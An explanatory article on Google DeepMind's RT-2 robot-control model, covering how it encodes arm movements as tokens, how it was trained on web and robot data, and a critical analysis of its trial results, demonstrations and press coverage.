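# Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) and the vision-language-action model

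## What RT-2 is and how it produces robot movements

RT-2, short for Robotics Transformer 2, is a robot-control model that Google DeepMind announced on 28 July 2023. It takes an image from a robot's camera and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs the next small movement of the robot's arm. Google DeepMind made it by further training two existing vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, typically to caption photographs or answer questions about them. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) presented versions with 5 billion, 12 billion and 55 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also introduced the name vision-language-action model (VLA) for models that, like RT-2, turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

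RT-2 describes each small movement of a robot arm with eight whole numbers. A model that already produces text can learn to produce these numbers as its answer to a question about a picture.

### Plentiful web data, scarce robot data

Text, pictures and video are abundant on the web, but Byrne and Tan (2023), in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, describe robot data as "extremely scarce and hard to acquire". PaLI-X learned mainly from about a billion web images with accompanying text. RT-2's robot demonstrations came from an earlier project, in which 13 robots produced about 130,000 recordings over 17 months, a little under 600 per robot per month. For each recording, a person stood within sight of the robot and steered it with a pair of virtual-reality remotes. Vanhoucke (2023), in *Speaking robot*, the post that announced RT-2, called it impractical to teach a robot first-hand about every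 object and situation it might meet.

Researchers had already tried to give robots some of the knowledge in language models. SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used a language model to help choose among 551 ready-made skills such as "pick up the sponge". The language model estimated the probability that each skill was a useful next step towards the user's request, and a second model estimated the probability that the skill would succeed in the current scene. SayCan multiplied the two probabilities, ran the skill with the highest product, and repeated the process until the best next step was "done". In an invented example, the language model gives "pick up the apple" 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3, but no apple is in view, so the second model gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The products are 0.06 and 0.24, so the robot looks for an apple.

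SayCan's language model received no images of the scene, and separate policies produced the robot's movements. A policy is a function that chooses a robot's next movement from what it observes. RT-2's direct predecessor, RT-1, was a policy with only 35 million parameters. In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained it on the 130,000 demonstrations, which covered more than 700 instructions in office kitchens. Its success rate (the share of trials in which the robot completed the instructed task) was 97% on seen tasks (instructions that appear in the robot training data) but 59% against unfamiliar backgrounds. RT-1 started from an image network and a sentence encoder that others had pretrained, but it had far less knowledge than a VLM of what things are and how they relate.

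*PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) converted images into the same kind of vectors that a language model uses for words and placed them among the words of the input, so that the model could plan from what the camera showed. Its output was still text. In one set-up, PaLM-E wrote a short instruction once a second, and a separate policy turned it into movements five times a second. In the kitchen experiments, RT-1 produced the movements. Vanhoucke likened this kind of arrangement to an "imperfect game of telephone". Brohan and colleagues objected that the controllers producing the movements gained nothing from the web-scale training of the model that instructed them.

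RT-2 is built on a pretrained VLM, called its backbone, and the same network produces the robot's movements without a separate controller. The PaLM-E version uses a 12-billion-parameter backbone that joins an 8-billion-parameter language model to a 4-billion-parameter vision model. Chen, Djolonga and colleagues (*PaLI-X*, 2023) built the other backbone, PaLI-X, for captioning, answering questions about images, reading documents and counting objects. It had no connection with robots. The larger of the two PaLI-X sizes used for RT-2 has about 55 billion parameters, of which 22 billion process images and 32 billion handle text together with the processed images.

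### One control step

The robot in most of the RT-2 work was a wheeled machine from Everyday Robots with a single arm and a two-fingered gripper as its end effector, the general term for the working end of a robot arm. At each step, RT-2 receives the camera image and a question in a fixed form, "what action should the robot take to", followed by an instruction such as "pick up the apple". The model answers with eight numbers, which software converts into a movement. After the arm moves, the camera takes a new image and the model receives the same question again. Engineers call this closed-loop control. If the apple rolls, the next image shows its new position, and the next eight numbers can account for this.

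The first number marks whether the attempt continues or ends; if it ends, the other seven have no effect (Chebotar and Yu, 2023). The next three numbers give the change in the gripper's position along the x, y and z axes, the three after that give its rotation about those axes, and the last sets how far the gripper extends. The position and rotation values are relative to the gripper's current position and orientation, so a long reach consists of many short movements. RT-1 used the same encoding for the arm but also had numbers for driving the wheeled base, which RT-2 omits.

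Positions and angles vary continuously, whereas a text model picks from a fixed list of symbols. RT-2 therefore divides the range of each continuous dimension into 256 equal intervals, or bins, and records only the number of the bin. For a value $v$ in a range from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$, with bins numbered from 0 to 255, the rule is

$$\text{bin} = \left\lfloor 256 \cdot \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} \right\rfloor$$

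with the top end of the range assigned to bin 255. The RT-2 paper does not give the physical ranges, so an example has to assume one. Take a range of −10 to +10 cm for movement along an axis. Each bin is then 20 cm divided by 256, or about 0.78 mm wide. A movement of +2 cm lies 12 cm above the bottom of the range, and 12/20 of 256 is 153.6, so it falls in bin 153. If the software turns 153 back into the middle of its bin, the arm moves 1.99 cm. Rounding on this scale matters little for picking up a can, though a wider range would make the steps coarser in proportion.

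In one example from Brohan and colleagues, the user's instruction is "I'm hungry". A variant of the model that writes a short plan before the numbers responds with a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, followed by the string "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The table uses the position range assumed earlier, −10 to +10 cm, and a rotation range assumed only to be symmetric about zero.

| Slot | Number | Reading under the assumptions |
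|---|---|---|
| Continue or terminate | 1 | Continue |
| Change in x | 128 | +0.4 mm, practically no movement |
| Change in y | 124 | −2.7 mm |
| Change in z | 136 | +6.6 mm |
| Rotation about x | 121 | About 5% of the largest negative turn |
| Rotation about y | 158 | About 24% of the largest positive turn |
| Rotation about z | 111 | About 13% of the largest negative turn |
| Gripper | 255 | The top of the gripper's range |

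It is safe to infer that 1 means "continue", since the published eight-number strings all begin with 1 and accompany movements. Most of their position values are also close to 128, the middle of the scale, as expected if the middle means no change and the arm moves in small steps.

Some of the published examples of the format are unreliable. A sample string in the paper's method description, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", has only seven numbers; Chebotar and Yu give the same string with the missing gripper value, 217, at the end. The overview figure in the version that Brohan, Brown and colleagues presented at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning pairs the numbers 5, 25 and 156 with rotations of 10, 25 and −7 degrees. These pairs don't fit a symmetric scale, on which 5 would be a large negative rotation and 156 a positive one, so the figure is probably not meant to be exact.

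### How a text model comes to output actions

Language models read and write text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. To produce text, the model calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats. RT-2 uses 256 tokens, called action tokens, to represent the 256 bins. The same 256 tokens are used for every dimension, so whether 128 refers to height or to rotation depends only on its place in the string.

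The two backbones represent bin numbers with different tokens. PaLI-X already has a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so bin 128 uses the token for "128". PaLM-E has no such set, so the team overwrote the 256 least frequently used tokens in its vocabulary by training the model to treat them as bin numbers. This should reduce the model's language ability only slightly, because the overwritten tokens are rare and make up a thousandth of its 256,000-token vocabulary.

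RT-2 produces actions without adding any parameters to the pretrained model. A common way to turn a pretrained network into a robot policy is to attach new layers that output motor commands, but those layers have to be trained from scratch on robot data. In RT-2, the same part of the network calculates probabilities for the word "donkey" and for action bin 153, and every weight that contributes to an answer about a photograph is available when the model produces a movement. Brohan and colleagues considered this complete sharing of weights a critical difference from earlier work that had used VLMs in robot policies. Later VLAs have produced actions in other ways.

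The encoding can also be shorter for a simpler robot. For a simulated arm that pushes blocks around a table, the team encoded movement in the plane as two numbers, each between −10 and +10.

Training looks the same as it does for any text model. Each moment of a demonstration supplies an image $x$, an instruction $i$ and the movement that the human operator made, which becomes eight tokens $w_1, \dots, w_8$. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

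$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} \log p(w_k \mid x, i, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

Minimizing $L$ trains the model to give a high probability to each token of the operator's movement, given the image, the instruction and the tokens before it. The product of the eight probabilities is the probability of the whole movement, so $L$, the negative sum of their logarithms, equals $-\log p(\text{movement} \mid x, i)$. Roboticists have long minimized this quantity in behavior cloning, which trains a policy to predict the actions recorded in demonstrations, so next-token prediction on action strings is the same procedure as behavior cloning.

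RT-2 therefore learns from imitation alone. Its training includes no reward for finishing a task, and the demonstrations from the RT-1 project were all successful. The loss also ignores how far a wrong bin is from the correct one. It depends only on the probability of the correct bin, so it penalises probability on the neighbouring bin, a miss of less than a millimetre in the example above, as heavily as probability at the far end of the range. The information that 153 is next to 154 has to come from the data or the backbone. PaLI-X may have a head start because it had already been trained on its integer tokens as ordinary numbers, whereas PaLM-E's overwritten tokens had no numerical order to begin with. The two versions differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether this matters.

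### Training on web and robot data together

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on new data. Fine-tuning on robot data alone risks erasing what the backbone learned earlier, because the new data doesn't reinforce a concept such as "strawberry" unless a demonstration involves one. Brohan and colleagues instead mixed the robot data with the backbone's original web data, a procedure they call co-fine-tuning. A single training batch contains both photographs with questions answered in words and robot camera images with questions answered in action tokens. In the developers' own trials, co-fine-tuning worked somewhat better in unfamiliar conditions than fine-tuning on robot data alone.

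There were far more web examples than robot examples, so sampling at random from the combined data would rarely have selected a robot example. The team raised the sampling weight of the robot data until it made up about 50% of the training mixture for the PaLI-X versions and about 66% for the PaLM-E version. PaLM-E's original training mixture contained only 8.9% robot-related data. The 55-billion-parameter model trained for 80,000 steps of 2,048 examples each, or about 164 million examples, about half of them from robots. The 12-billion-parameter model used smaller batches of 512 but trained for a million steps.

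The web data in the training mixture is also the source of anything RT-2 can do that no demonstrator showed it. The paper calls these capabilities emergent, meaning that they come from web pretraining and are absent from the robot data. The researchers expected RT-2 to gain concepts this way, such as a new noun or a relation between objects, but not new physical motions.

Because RT-2 is trained on both web and robot data, it could respond to a request for a robot action with a sentence, which a robot arm cannot execute. When the prompt asks for an action, the software therefore restricts the model to valid action tokens, while for ordinary questions the model can use its whole vocabulary. The restriction guarantees a well-formed command, but whether the command is sensible depends on the training.

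### Running the model over a network

Brohan and colleagues had designed RT-1 so that it wouldn't be much slower than a person. Human operators took two to four seconds to carry out the instructions, so the team calculated that the robot needed at least three commands a second. Other delays in the system left the model less than 100 milliseconds to produce each command. The team therefore kept RT-1 small and had it predict each part of an action without feeding back in the parts it had already predicted.

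The largest RT-2 model has roughly 1,600 times as many parameters as RT-1 and generates its tokens one at a time, as language models do, so neither a computer on the robot nor an ordinary desktop machine could run it fast enough. Google DeepMind ran the model in a data centre on a group of TPUs, Google's own machine-learning chips, and the robot queried it over the network. This setup could control several robots at once. The 55-billion-parameter model produced one to three commands a second, and the 5-billion-parameter model about five. Over a ten-second task, the larger model could therefore update the robot's movements based on the current scene 10 to 30 times, and the smaller one about 50 times.

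The largest RT-2 model, at its fastest, only just reaches the minimum control rate that RT-1's designers had set. That was enough for picking up objects and moving them around a kitchen counter. For tasks that demand faster control, Brohan and colleagues warned that the computation needed to run the model could become a major bottleneck. They suggested looking into quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's outputs.

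## Google DeepMind's controlled robot trials

Google DeepMind tested RT-2 in about 6,000 robot trials. In each trial, the robot received an instruction and either completed the task or failed. Brohan and colleagues tested whether RT-2 could still perform the tasks in its robot data, cope with unfamiliar objects and places, and follow instructions that depend on knowledge from the web. They also varied the model's size and training to see how these affected its performance. The trials covered many combinations of model and test, so some published success rates are based on only 15 or 20 trials.

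### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar conditions

The team compared two versions of RT-2, the 55-billion-parameter PaLI-X version and the 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E version, with four other policies. All six learned from the same robot demonstrations, so RT-2 had no advantage in robot data. Each of the other policies lacks something that RT-2 has:

- RT-1 has no VLM, so it gives a first indication of whether pretraining on images and text together matters.
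- VC-1 and R3M are image networks that other researchers had pretrained for robotics, R3M on videos of human activities. The team connected each of them to RT-1's action-producing layers and trained the whole network. They show how far pretrained vision gets without a VLM.
- MOO uses a VLM only to find the object named in the instruction. The VLM marks the object with a single coloured pixel in the camera image, and a separate policy produces the movements. It shows whether a VLM is just as useful when it only locates objects.

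RT-2 performed about as well as RT-1 on seen tasks. The team reused the test suite from the RT-1 project, which had over 200 instructions to pick up, move, knock over or stand up objects and to use drawers. They varied the object positions, robot position and time of day. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded in 91% of trials, the PaLM-E version in 93% and RT-1 in 92%, compared with 75% for MOO, 63% for VC-1 and 45% for R3M. RT-1 had succeeded in 97% of trials when Brohan and colleagues first tested it on this suite, so gaps of a point or two between models mean very little.

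The differences appeared in unfamiliar conditions. The team tested with new objects, backgrounds and environments, each with an easy and a hard set of instructions. The easy new environment was a kitchen sink, and the hard one was an office desk with monitors and accessories. The trial counts in the table are estimates.

| Test | Trials per model | RT-2 (PaLI-X) | RT-2 (PaLM-E) | MOO | RT-1 | R3M | VC-1 |
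|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects, easy | 50 | 70% | 84% | 58% | 31% | 32% | 34% |
| New objects, hard | 21 | 62% | 76% | 48% | 43% | 14% | 10% |
| New backgrounds, easy | 24 | 96% | 75% | 38% | 71% | 13% | 13% |
| New backgrounds, hard | 34 | 48% | 71% | 41% | 9% | 9% | 3% |
| New environments, easy | 90 | 63% | 36% | 19% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| New environments, hard | 66 | 35% | 33% | 3% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
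| Average of the six tests | | 62% | 62% | 35% | 32% | 12% | 10% |

The estimates are needed because Brohan and colleagues describe this test as "over 280 tasks" but list only 138 instructions, each of which they ran between one and five times. Nearly all the percentages fit a total of 285 trials per model. For example, the 96% on easy backgrounds is 23 successes in 24 trials, or 12 instructions run twice each. "Over 280 tasks" therefore probably means over 280 trials, not that many different tasks.

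The published averages give each of the six tests equal weight, although some had four times as many trials as others. Weighting every trial equally gives success rates of about 59% for the PaLI-X version of RT-2, 54% for the PaLM-E version, 28% for MOO and 27% for RT-1. On either calculation, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as the best of the other policies, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

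Success rates varied widely around the 62% average. The PaLI-X version almost never failed against easy new backgrounds but failed in about two-thirds of the trials at the office desk. Some tests also combine more than one difficulty. Of the 17 instructions for hard backgrounds, 14 involve objects from the list of hard new objects. At the desk, nine of the 33 instructions are to push something sideways or point at it, and neither action is among the skills listed for the training data. A low score there could be due to the unfamiliar desk, the unfamiliar action or both.

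The two versions of RT-2 had the same average success rate but differed on individual tests. Brohan and colleagues observed that the PaLM-E version seemed better in the hard tests and worse in the easy ones. This pattern held in four of the six tests. The exceptions were easy objects, where the PaLM-E version was ahead, and hard environments, where it was slightly behind. Its clearest weakness was at the kitchen sink, where it succeeded in 36% of trials, compared with 63% for the PaLI-X version. With about 90 trials each, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

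PaLM-E's training data is a further complication. Driess and colleagues had trained the model partly on material from a robot in a kitchen, including 2,912 recorded sequences from the SayCan project. In a footnote, Brohan and colleagues acknowledged that some of these robot images could resemble the scenes in the generalization tests, but said that none of the examples included the low-level actions under test. PaLM-E therefore could not have learned the movements in advance, though training on similar images might still have helped it recognize what was in front of the robot, which is much of what these tests measure. The main result doesn't depend on PaLM-E, however, because the PaLI-X version reached the same average with a backbone that had no connection with robots.

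The number of trials can also be a misleading measure of how broad a test is. For claims about unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, counts objects rather than trials. All ten instructions in the easy object test involve a banana, an Oreo, a pear or coconut water, so its 50 or so trials apparently cover only four new objects. The hard test had fewer than half as many trials but used a different object in each, including an egg separator, a wrist watch and an octopus toy. It is better evidence that RT-2 can handle new objects in general, and RT-2 was ahead on that test too.

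### Instructions that depend on web knowledge

The team also tested what the RT-2 paper calls emergent capabilities, meaning those that come from web pretraining. Language model researchers more often use the word for abilities that appear only once a model is large enough, but the RT-2 paper makes no such claim about size. The instruction "move coke can to Taylor Swift" tests an emergent capability in the paper's sense because the model learned to move cans from the robot data but could have learned what the singer looks like only from the web data.

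To choose the tests, Brohan and colleagues first searched for tasks that would need both web knowledge and robot experience, and then defined three categories:

- Symbol understanding: moving an object to a letter, number or picture, as in "move apple to tree" or "push coke can on top of heart".
- Reasoning: arithmetic ("move banana near the answer of three times two"), logos ("move cup to a search engine"), nutrition ("pick a healthy drink"), and colours and languages ("mueve la manzana al vaso verde", Spanish for "move the apple to the green cup").
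- Person recognition: moving a can to a picture of a celebrity or of someone matching a description, such as "person with glasses".

The team ran 38 instructions five times each, which makes 190 trials per model. It compared both versions of RT-2 with RT-1 and VC-1. The published percentages convert exactly into numbers of successes:

| Category | Trials per model | RT-2 (PaLI-X) | RT-2 (PaLM-E) | RT-1 | VC-1 |
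|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol understanding | 50 | 40 | 17 | 8 | 6 |
| Reasoning: arithmetic | 20 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Reasoning: logos | 25 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning: nutrition | 25 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Reasoning: colours and languages | 40 | 23 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Person recognition | 30 | 16 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| All trials | 190 | 109 | 76 | 34 | 22 |
| Published average | | 60% | 40% | 17% | 11% |

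The published averages differ slightly from the totals because they give the three main categories equal weight. By either measure, the PaLI-X version succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1, and the PaLM-E version more than twice as often. Some of RT-1's successes were probably luck, because a policy that ignores the symbol will sometimes put the can in the right place if there are only a few options. RT-2's much higher totals show that it used information missing from the robot data. All the models had the same demonstrations, so the most plausible source is the backbone's pretraining.

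Outside symbol understanding, the PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded in 69 of 140 trials, just under half. Most of its lead over the PaLM-E version came from the symbol tests, where it had 23 more successes, compared with ten more in the remaining categories combined.

Brohan and colleagues reported that the PaLM-E version did slightly better at arithmetic and attributed this to its different pretraining data. It succeeded in seven of 20 trials, and the other version succeeded in five of 20. If the two models were equally good, a gap of two or more would still occur more often than not, so the difference needs no explanation. The 20 trials also used only four instructions, one of which, "move banana to 2", involves no arithmetic.

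Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy under the usual statistical conventions (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). So 190 trials are enough to distinguish RT-2 from RT-1 but too few to rank models that are ten percentage points apart, and the results for individual categories are even less precise.

The choice of tests may also have favoured the PaLI-X version. The researchers had explored emergent capabilities informally with that version before they measured them. If those explorations shaped the test instructions, the tests would lean towards tasks the model was already known to do. The 60% figure would then overstate how often RT-2 would succeed at requests from someone who had never seen it work. This bias would not explain why RT-1 did so badly on the same requests.

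### Model size, pretraining and co-fine-tuning

The largest RT-2 model has over a thousand times as many parameters as RT-1, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of web pretraining from that of size. The models differ in other ways too. For example, RT-1 receives the six most recent camera images, and it also had some pretraining.

Brohan and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time. They used two sizes of the PaLI-X version and repeated the six tests with new objects, backgrounds and environments.

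| Size | Training | Average over the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | From scratch, on robot data | 9% |
| 5 billion | Pretrained, then fine-tuned on robot data alone | 42% |
| 5 billion | Pretrained, then co-fine-tuned | 44% |
| 55 billion | Pretrained, then fine-tuned on robot data alone | 52% |
| 55 billion | Pretrained, then co-fine-tuned | 63% |

The last row describes the same model and results as the 62% in the earlier table. The six success rates average 62.3%, so the 63% is probably a rounding error.

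Pretraining had the largest effect. With the same design and number of parameters, a pretrained model scored 42% and one trained from scratch scored 9%. The model trained from scratch scored 46% against easy new backgrounds and 10% with hard new objects, and failed every trial in the other four tests. It did much worse than RT-1 despite having about 140 times as many parameters, so RT-2's lead over RT-1 cannot come from size alone. The team did not train a 55-billion-parameter model from scratch because the smaller one had done so poorly.

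Increasing the size of the pretrained models from 5 billion to 55 billion parameters also improved results, adding 10 points with fine-tuning and 19 with co-fine-tuning. The smaller co-fine-tuned model trained for 270,000 steps and the larger one for 80,000, with the same number of examples per step. So the larger model did better after fewer than a third as many examples, although each example took far more computation.

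The evidence for co-fine-tuning, in which the web data stays in the training mixture, is weaker. It raised the average success rate by 11 points at 55 billion parameters but by 2 at 5 billion. Based on the estimated trial counts, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 2-point gain could easily be due to chance. In the smaller model, co-fine-tuning raised success with easy new objects from 24% to 60% but lowered it against hard new backgrounds from 50% to 29%. At 55 billion parameters, results improved on five of the six tests and worsened on none, so the benefit there is probably real.

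However, the evidence for that benefit comes from comparing two trained models, and training the same model twice can produce somewhat different policies. Brohan and colleagues suggested that the web data prevented forgetting, but the trials measured only task success, so they cannot show whether it did. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) later found no clear advantage for co-fine-tuning with more varied robot data.

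### A simulated benchmark

The team also tested the method on Language-Table, a public benchmark in which a simulated arm pushes objects around a table. *Interactive Language* (2022) introduced it with 696 task variations in five families and automatic scoring, so no person has to judge whether a trial succeeded. For this test, Brohan and colleagues trained a separate model from a 3-billion-parameter version of PaLI, the predecessor of PaLI-X.

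The RT-2 model's success rate was 90 ± 10%, compared with 77 ± 4% for LAVA, a policy from the benchmark's developers, 74 ± 13% for RT-1, and 72 ± 3% for BC-Zero, an earlier imitation-learning policy. The RT-2 paper does not define the ± values. If they are ranges of uncertainty, those for the RT-2 model and RT-1 overlap, so the lead over RT-1 is less certain than the 16-point gap suggests.

The result is useful mainly because it comes from a different robot and a benchmark that others can run. It shows less about why the model did well. Besides actions, the model learned to predict the instruction, the arm's position, the time between two images and whether the task had succeeded. Brohan and colleagues credited VLM pretraining and the larger model's capacity, but they did not test a version without pretraining or without the extra prediction tasks.

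### How the team ran the trials

Google DeepMind's researchers designed the tests, ran the robots and reported the results. In the trials of emergent capabilities, they ran all four models one after another in the same conditions. This reduces the chance that a change in lighting or a misplaced object will affect one model more than another. The paper describes this procedure only for those trials. It does not mention whether the evaluators knew which model was controlling the robot, and it gives no margins of error for the real-robot results.

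*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a later study from Toyota Research Institute, used a stricter design. The team ran the policies in random order without telling the evaluators which was which. Evaluators matched each starting scene to a reference image and ran 50 real-world trials per task, policy and condition. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* quotes the team's warning of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise" because their tests have too little power to detect real differences.

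RT-2's main results are too large to be noise. In the emergent trials, the PaLI-X version had 75 more successes than RT-1 out of 190, and scoring errors on the scale that the Toyota group found would barely change that. Knowing which model was running could have influenced evaluators more than ordinary mistakes would, for instance in how they set out the objects or judged a near miss, but it probably could not have tripled a success rate. The lack of blinding is one more reason for caution about smaller differences, such as those between the two RT-2 versions in a single category.

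All the success rates on real robots come from one type of machine, the wheeled robot from Everyday Robots that was also used to collect the training data. The unfamiliar environments were a sink and a desk, where most tasks were to pick up or move an object. The trials are therefore strong evidence that RT-2 generalized better than the other policies on this robot, but they do not show how well it would work with another arm or in someone's home.

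## Demonstrations, press visits and reported failures

Google DeepMind published pictures and videos of RT-2 carrying out individual requests, and let a journalist watch it for an hour. Such demonstrations can prove that a behaviour is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often it occurs, because the presenters choose which attempts to show.

If RT-2 could carry out a request only one time in ten, it would have about a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A video of that success would look no different from a video of a robot that never failed.

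### Requests from outside the robot data

Brohan and colleagues found several of their examples by trying out requests on the PaLI-X version. One was "pick up the bag about to fall off the table". There were two bags, and the robot chose the precarious one. The team saw this as physical understanding, but a model trained on captioned photographs might connect "about to fall" with an object hanging over an edge without being able to predict how the object will move. A robot choosing between the two bags at random would also be right half the time.

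Another request was "put strawberry into the correct bowl". The instruction doesn't specify what makes a bowl correct, so the model has to recognize the strawberry, consider what is in the bowls and infer that the correct one is the one with similar fruit. Neither request was in the robot data, though the demonstrations included the movements of picking up bags and putting objects into bowls.

A third example came from a real-world version of the Language-Table benchmark. Chebotar and Yu showed a robot arm pushing a ketchup bottle to a blue cube. The cube was the only object on the table that had appeared in the training data.

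### Writing a plan before acting

Several news reports repeated two examples from a variant of RT-2 that generates some text before its action tokens. When a user needed to hammer a nail and asked which object in the scene might help, the model output "Rocks" and the arm picked up a rock. When asked to choose a drink for a tired person, it chose an energy drink.

The variant uses chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. The words of the plan become part of the input for the action tokens that follow. For an image $x$ and an instruction $i$,

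$$p(\text{plan}, \text{movement} \mid x, i) = p(\text{plan} \mid x, i)\; p(\text{movement} \mid x, i, \text{plan})$$

The first factor is the probability of the plan, given the image and the instruction. Choosing a plan is much like answering a question about a photograph, which the backbone learned to do from web data. The second factor is the probability of the movement once the plan is written. Predicting that movement is close to what the robot demonstrations taught. Without a written plan, the model has to work out in a single step both what the user wants and how to move.

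The published outputs suggest how this helps:

| Request | Text before the action tokens |
|---|---|
| "Bring me a drink" | "pick 7up can" |
| "Pick the object that is different from all other objects" | "pick rxbar chocolate" |
| "Move the green objects together" | "move green can near green rice chip bag" |
| "Move all the objects together" | "move green can near green rice chip bag" |

Each plan turns an open-ended request into an instruction worded like those in the robot data, such as "pick" an object or "move" one object "near" another. Chebotar and Yu wrote that the approach could plan "long-horizon skill sequences", but each plan in the table names a single skill. The printed plan for moving all the objects together covers only one move, though the task might take several.

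To make the variant, Brohan and colleagues added a plan to the robot training examples and trained the PaLM-E version for a few hundred more steps, less than a thousandth of the million it had already completed. Such brief training probably taught the model a format more than a new ability. PaLM-E had already learned to write short instructions for a separate robot policy, so the variant could use that skill and then produce the movement itself.

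The team judged the variant only qualitatively. They observed that it could handle more sophisticated commands and credited the written plan, but they did not run the ordinary model on the same requests to compare success rates. The plan may well have helped, but the ordinary model might have picked up the rock without it. The most similar tests that were scored were nutrition requests such as "pick a healthy drink", which the two ordinary versions of RT-2 completed a little less than half the time.

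### A columnist's visit

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, watched RT-2 for an hour in July 2023 and described the visit in *Aided by A.I. Language Models, Google's Robots Are Getting Smart* (2023). An engineer told the robot to pick up the "extinct animal", and it picked up a toy dinosaur. It also moved a toy Volkswagen to a German flag. Roose tried to get it to pick up a soccer ball by asking for "Lionel Messi", and it succeeded on its first try.

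The Messi request is the most informative of the three because Roose chose the words himself. Google's engineers had probably tried requests like the other two, since the picture at the top of Chebotar and Yu's post shows a robot arm picking up a toy dinosaur, and one of their published examples is "move banana to Germany". Even the Messi test used Google's robot, objects and room, and Roose did not report how many attempts succeeded or failed.

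Roose reported two mistakes. The robot misjudged the flavour of a canned drink, and when asked to name the fruit on the table, a banana, it answered "white". Google attributed the second mistake to a brief Wi-Fi failure, during which the robot had reused a stored answer to an earlier question. This explanation is plausible, since the robot reaches RT-2 over a network, but Roose could not have checked it as a visitor. If it is correct, the mistake came from the software around the model. It would still be a flaw, because the system presented an old answer as new instead of reporting the lost connection.

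Vincent Vanhoucke, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, told Roose that language models had made the group reconsider its entire research programme and had invalidated much of its earlier work. His account is good evidence of how seriously Google took the approach, but not of how reliably RT-2 worked. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, praised how RT-2 linked the meaning of words to a robot's actions.

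Roose also raised the risk of using language models to control robots, since the models often make mistakes. Goldberg considered the risks remote because the robots were only pushing objects around on tables in a laboratory. That reasoning would not apply to a robot working in someone's home.

Google said each robot used sensors to avoid bumping into people and objects, and had a large red button on its back that stopped it. Google also said it could train its robots to avoid certain actions, such as picking up containers of water, which might spill and damage the hardware. The button and sensors would work the same way whichever model controlled the robot. They reduce the risk of collisions, but they would not prevent the robot from misunderstanding a request and picking up the wrong object. Brohan and colleagues reported no tests of these features.

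### Other reports of the launch

Several other outlets covered the launch by summarizing Google's blog posts. The Next Web's *New DeepMind AI model can control robotic actions it was never trained* (2023) described the rock and the ketchup bottle, but gave 62% as RT-2's success rate on requests that depend on web knowledge, such as placing oranges in a matching bowl. The 62% comes from the tests with new objects, backgrounds and environments. In the web-knowledge tests, the better version of RT-2 averaged 60% and RT-1 averaged 17%, so the error hardly changed RT-2's figure but almost doubled RT-1's.

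VentureBeat's *DeepMind unveils RT-2, a new AI that makes robots smarter* repeated Google's point that RT-2 needed only a small amount of robot data, and also mentioned the 130,000 demonstrations used to train it. That is small next to the web data, but few robotics laboratories have the resources to collect as much.

SiliconANGLE's *Google unveils RT-2, an AI language model for telling robots* (2023) added its own interpretation that once the robot had recognized the trash and a bin, throwing the trash away would be "a simple mechanical task" of grabbing and dropping. None of these three articles described anything a reporter had seen the robot do, so their agreement with Google's account is not further evidence that it is true.

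### Could RT-2 throw away trash?

Google's public announcement used trash as its main example. Vanhoucke wrote that RT-2 could identify trash without explicit training and had an idea of how to throw it away, "even though it's never been trained to take that action". Brohan and colleagues, however, wrote that web data did not enable the robot to perform new motions. Its physical skills remained limited to those in the robot data, though it could use them in new ways.

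Whether the two statements conflict depends on what "action" means. If it means a physical movement, the announcement is wrong or at least misleading. Of the 735 different instructions in the robot data, Brohan and colleagues counted 130 for picking up objects and 84 for placing them into receptacles, such as "place brown chip bag into white bowl". Vanhoucke also lists a bag of chips among his examples of things that become trash, and putting an empty one in a bin would take much the same movements.

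The statements are compatible if "action" means the whole task of throwing away trash. No training instruction would need to mention trash, because the web data could supply the knowledge that a crumpled wrapper is trash and that trash goes in a bin, while the robot data supplied the picking and placing. RT-2 handled the strawberry and the bowl this way, so the claim is believable. NBC Boston worded it more cautiously, reporting that RT-2 could help a robot complete the task even without explicit training on "the exact steps". But the robot data did cover the steps, and only applying them to trash would be new.

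Even on this reading, the bin has to be within reach of the arm, because RT-2 cannot drive the robot's base. Vanhoucke pointed out that a bag of chips becomes trash only after someone eats the chips. RT-2 chooses its movements from the current camera image and has no record of anyone eating, so it would have to judge from the bag's appearance whether it was empty.

None of the test instructions that Brohan and colleagues listed mentions trash. The closest are to put or drop a can, sponge or cloth into a sink, and the team did not publish separate success rates for these. RT-2 may have been able to throw away trash under suitable conditions, but no success rate has been published for that task.

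### What RT-2 did badly

In an appendix, Brohan and colleagues listed four kinds of task at which RT-2 seemed to perform poorly:

- grasping an object by a particular part, such as its handle
- making motions that were not in the robot data, such as wiping with a towel or using a tool
- making dexterous or precise movements, such as folding a towel
- reasoning through several layers of indirection

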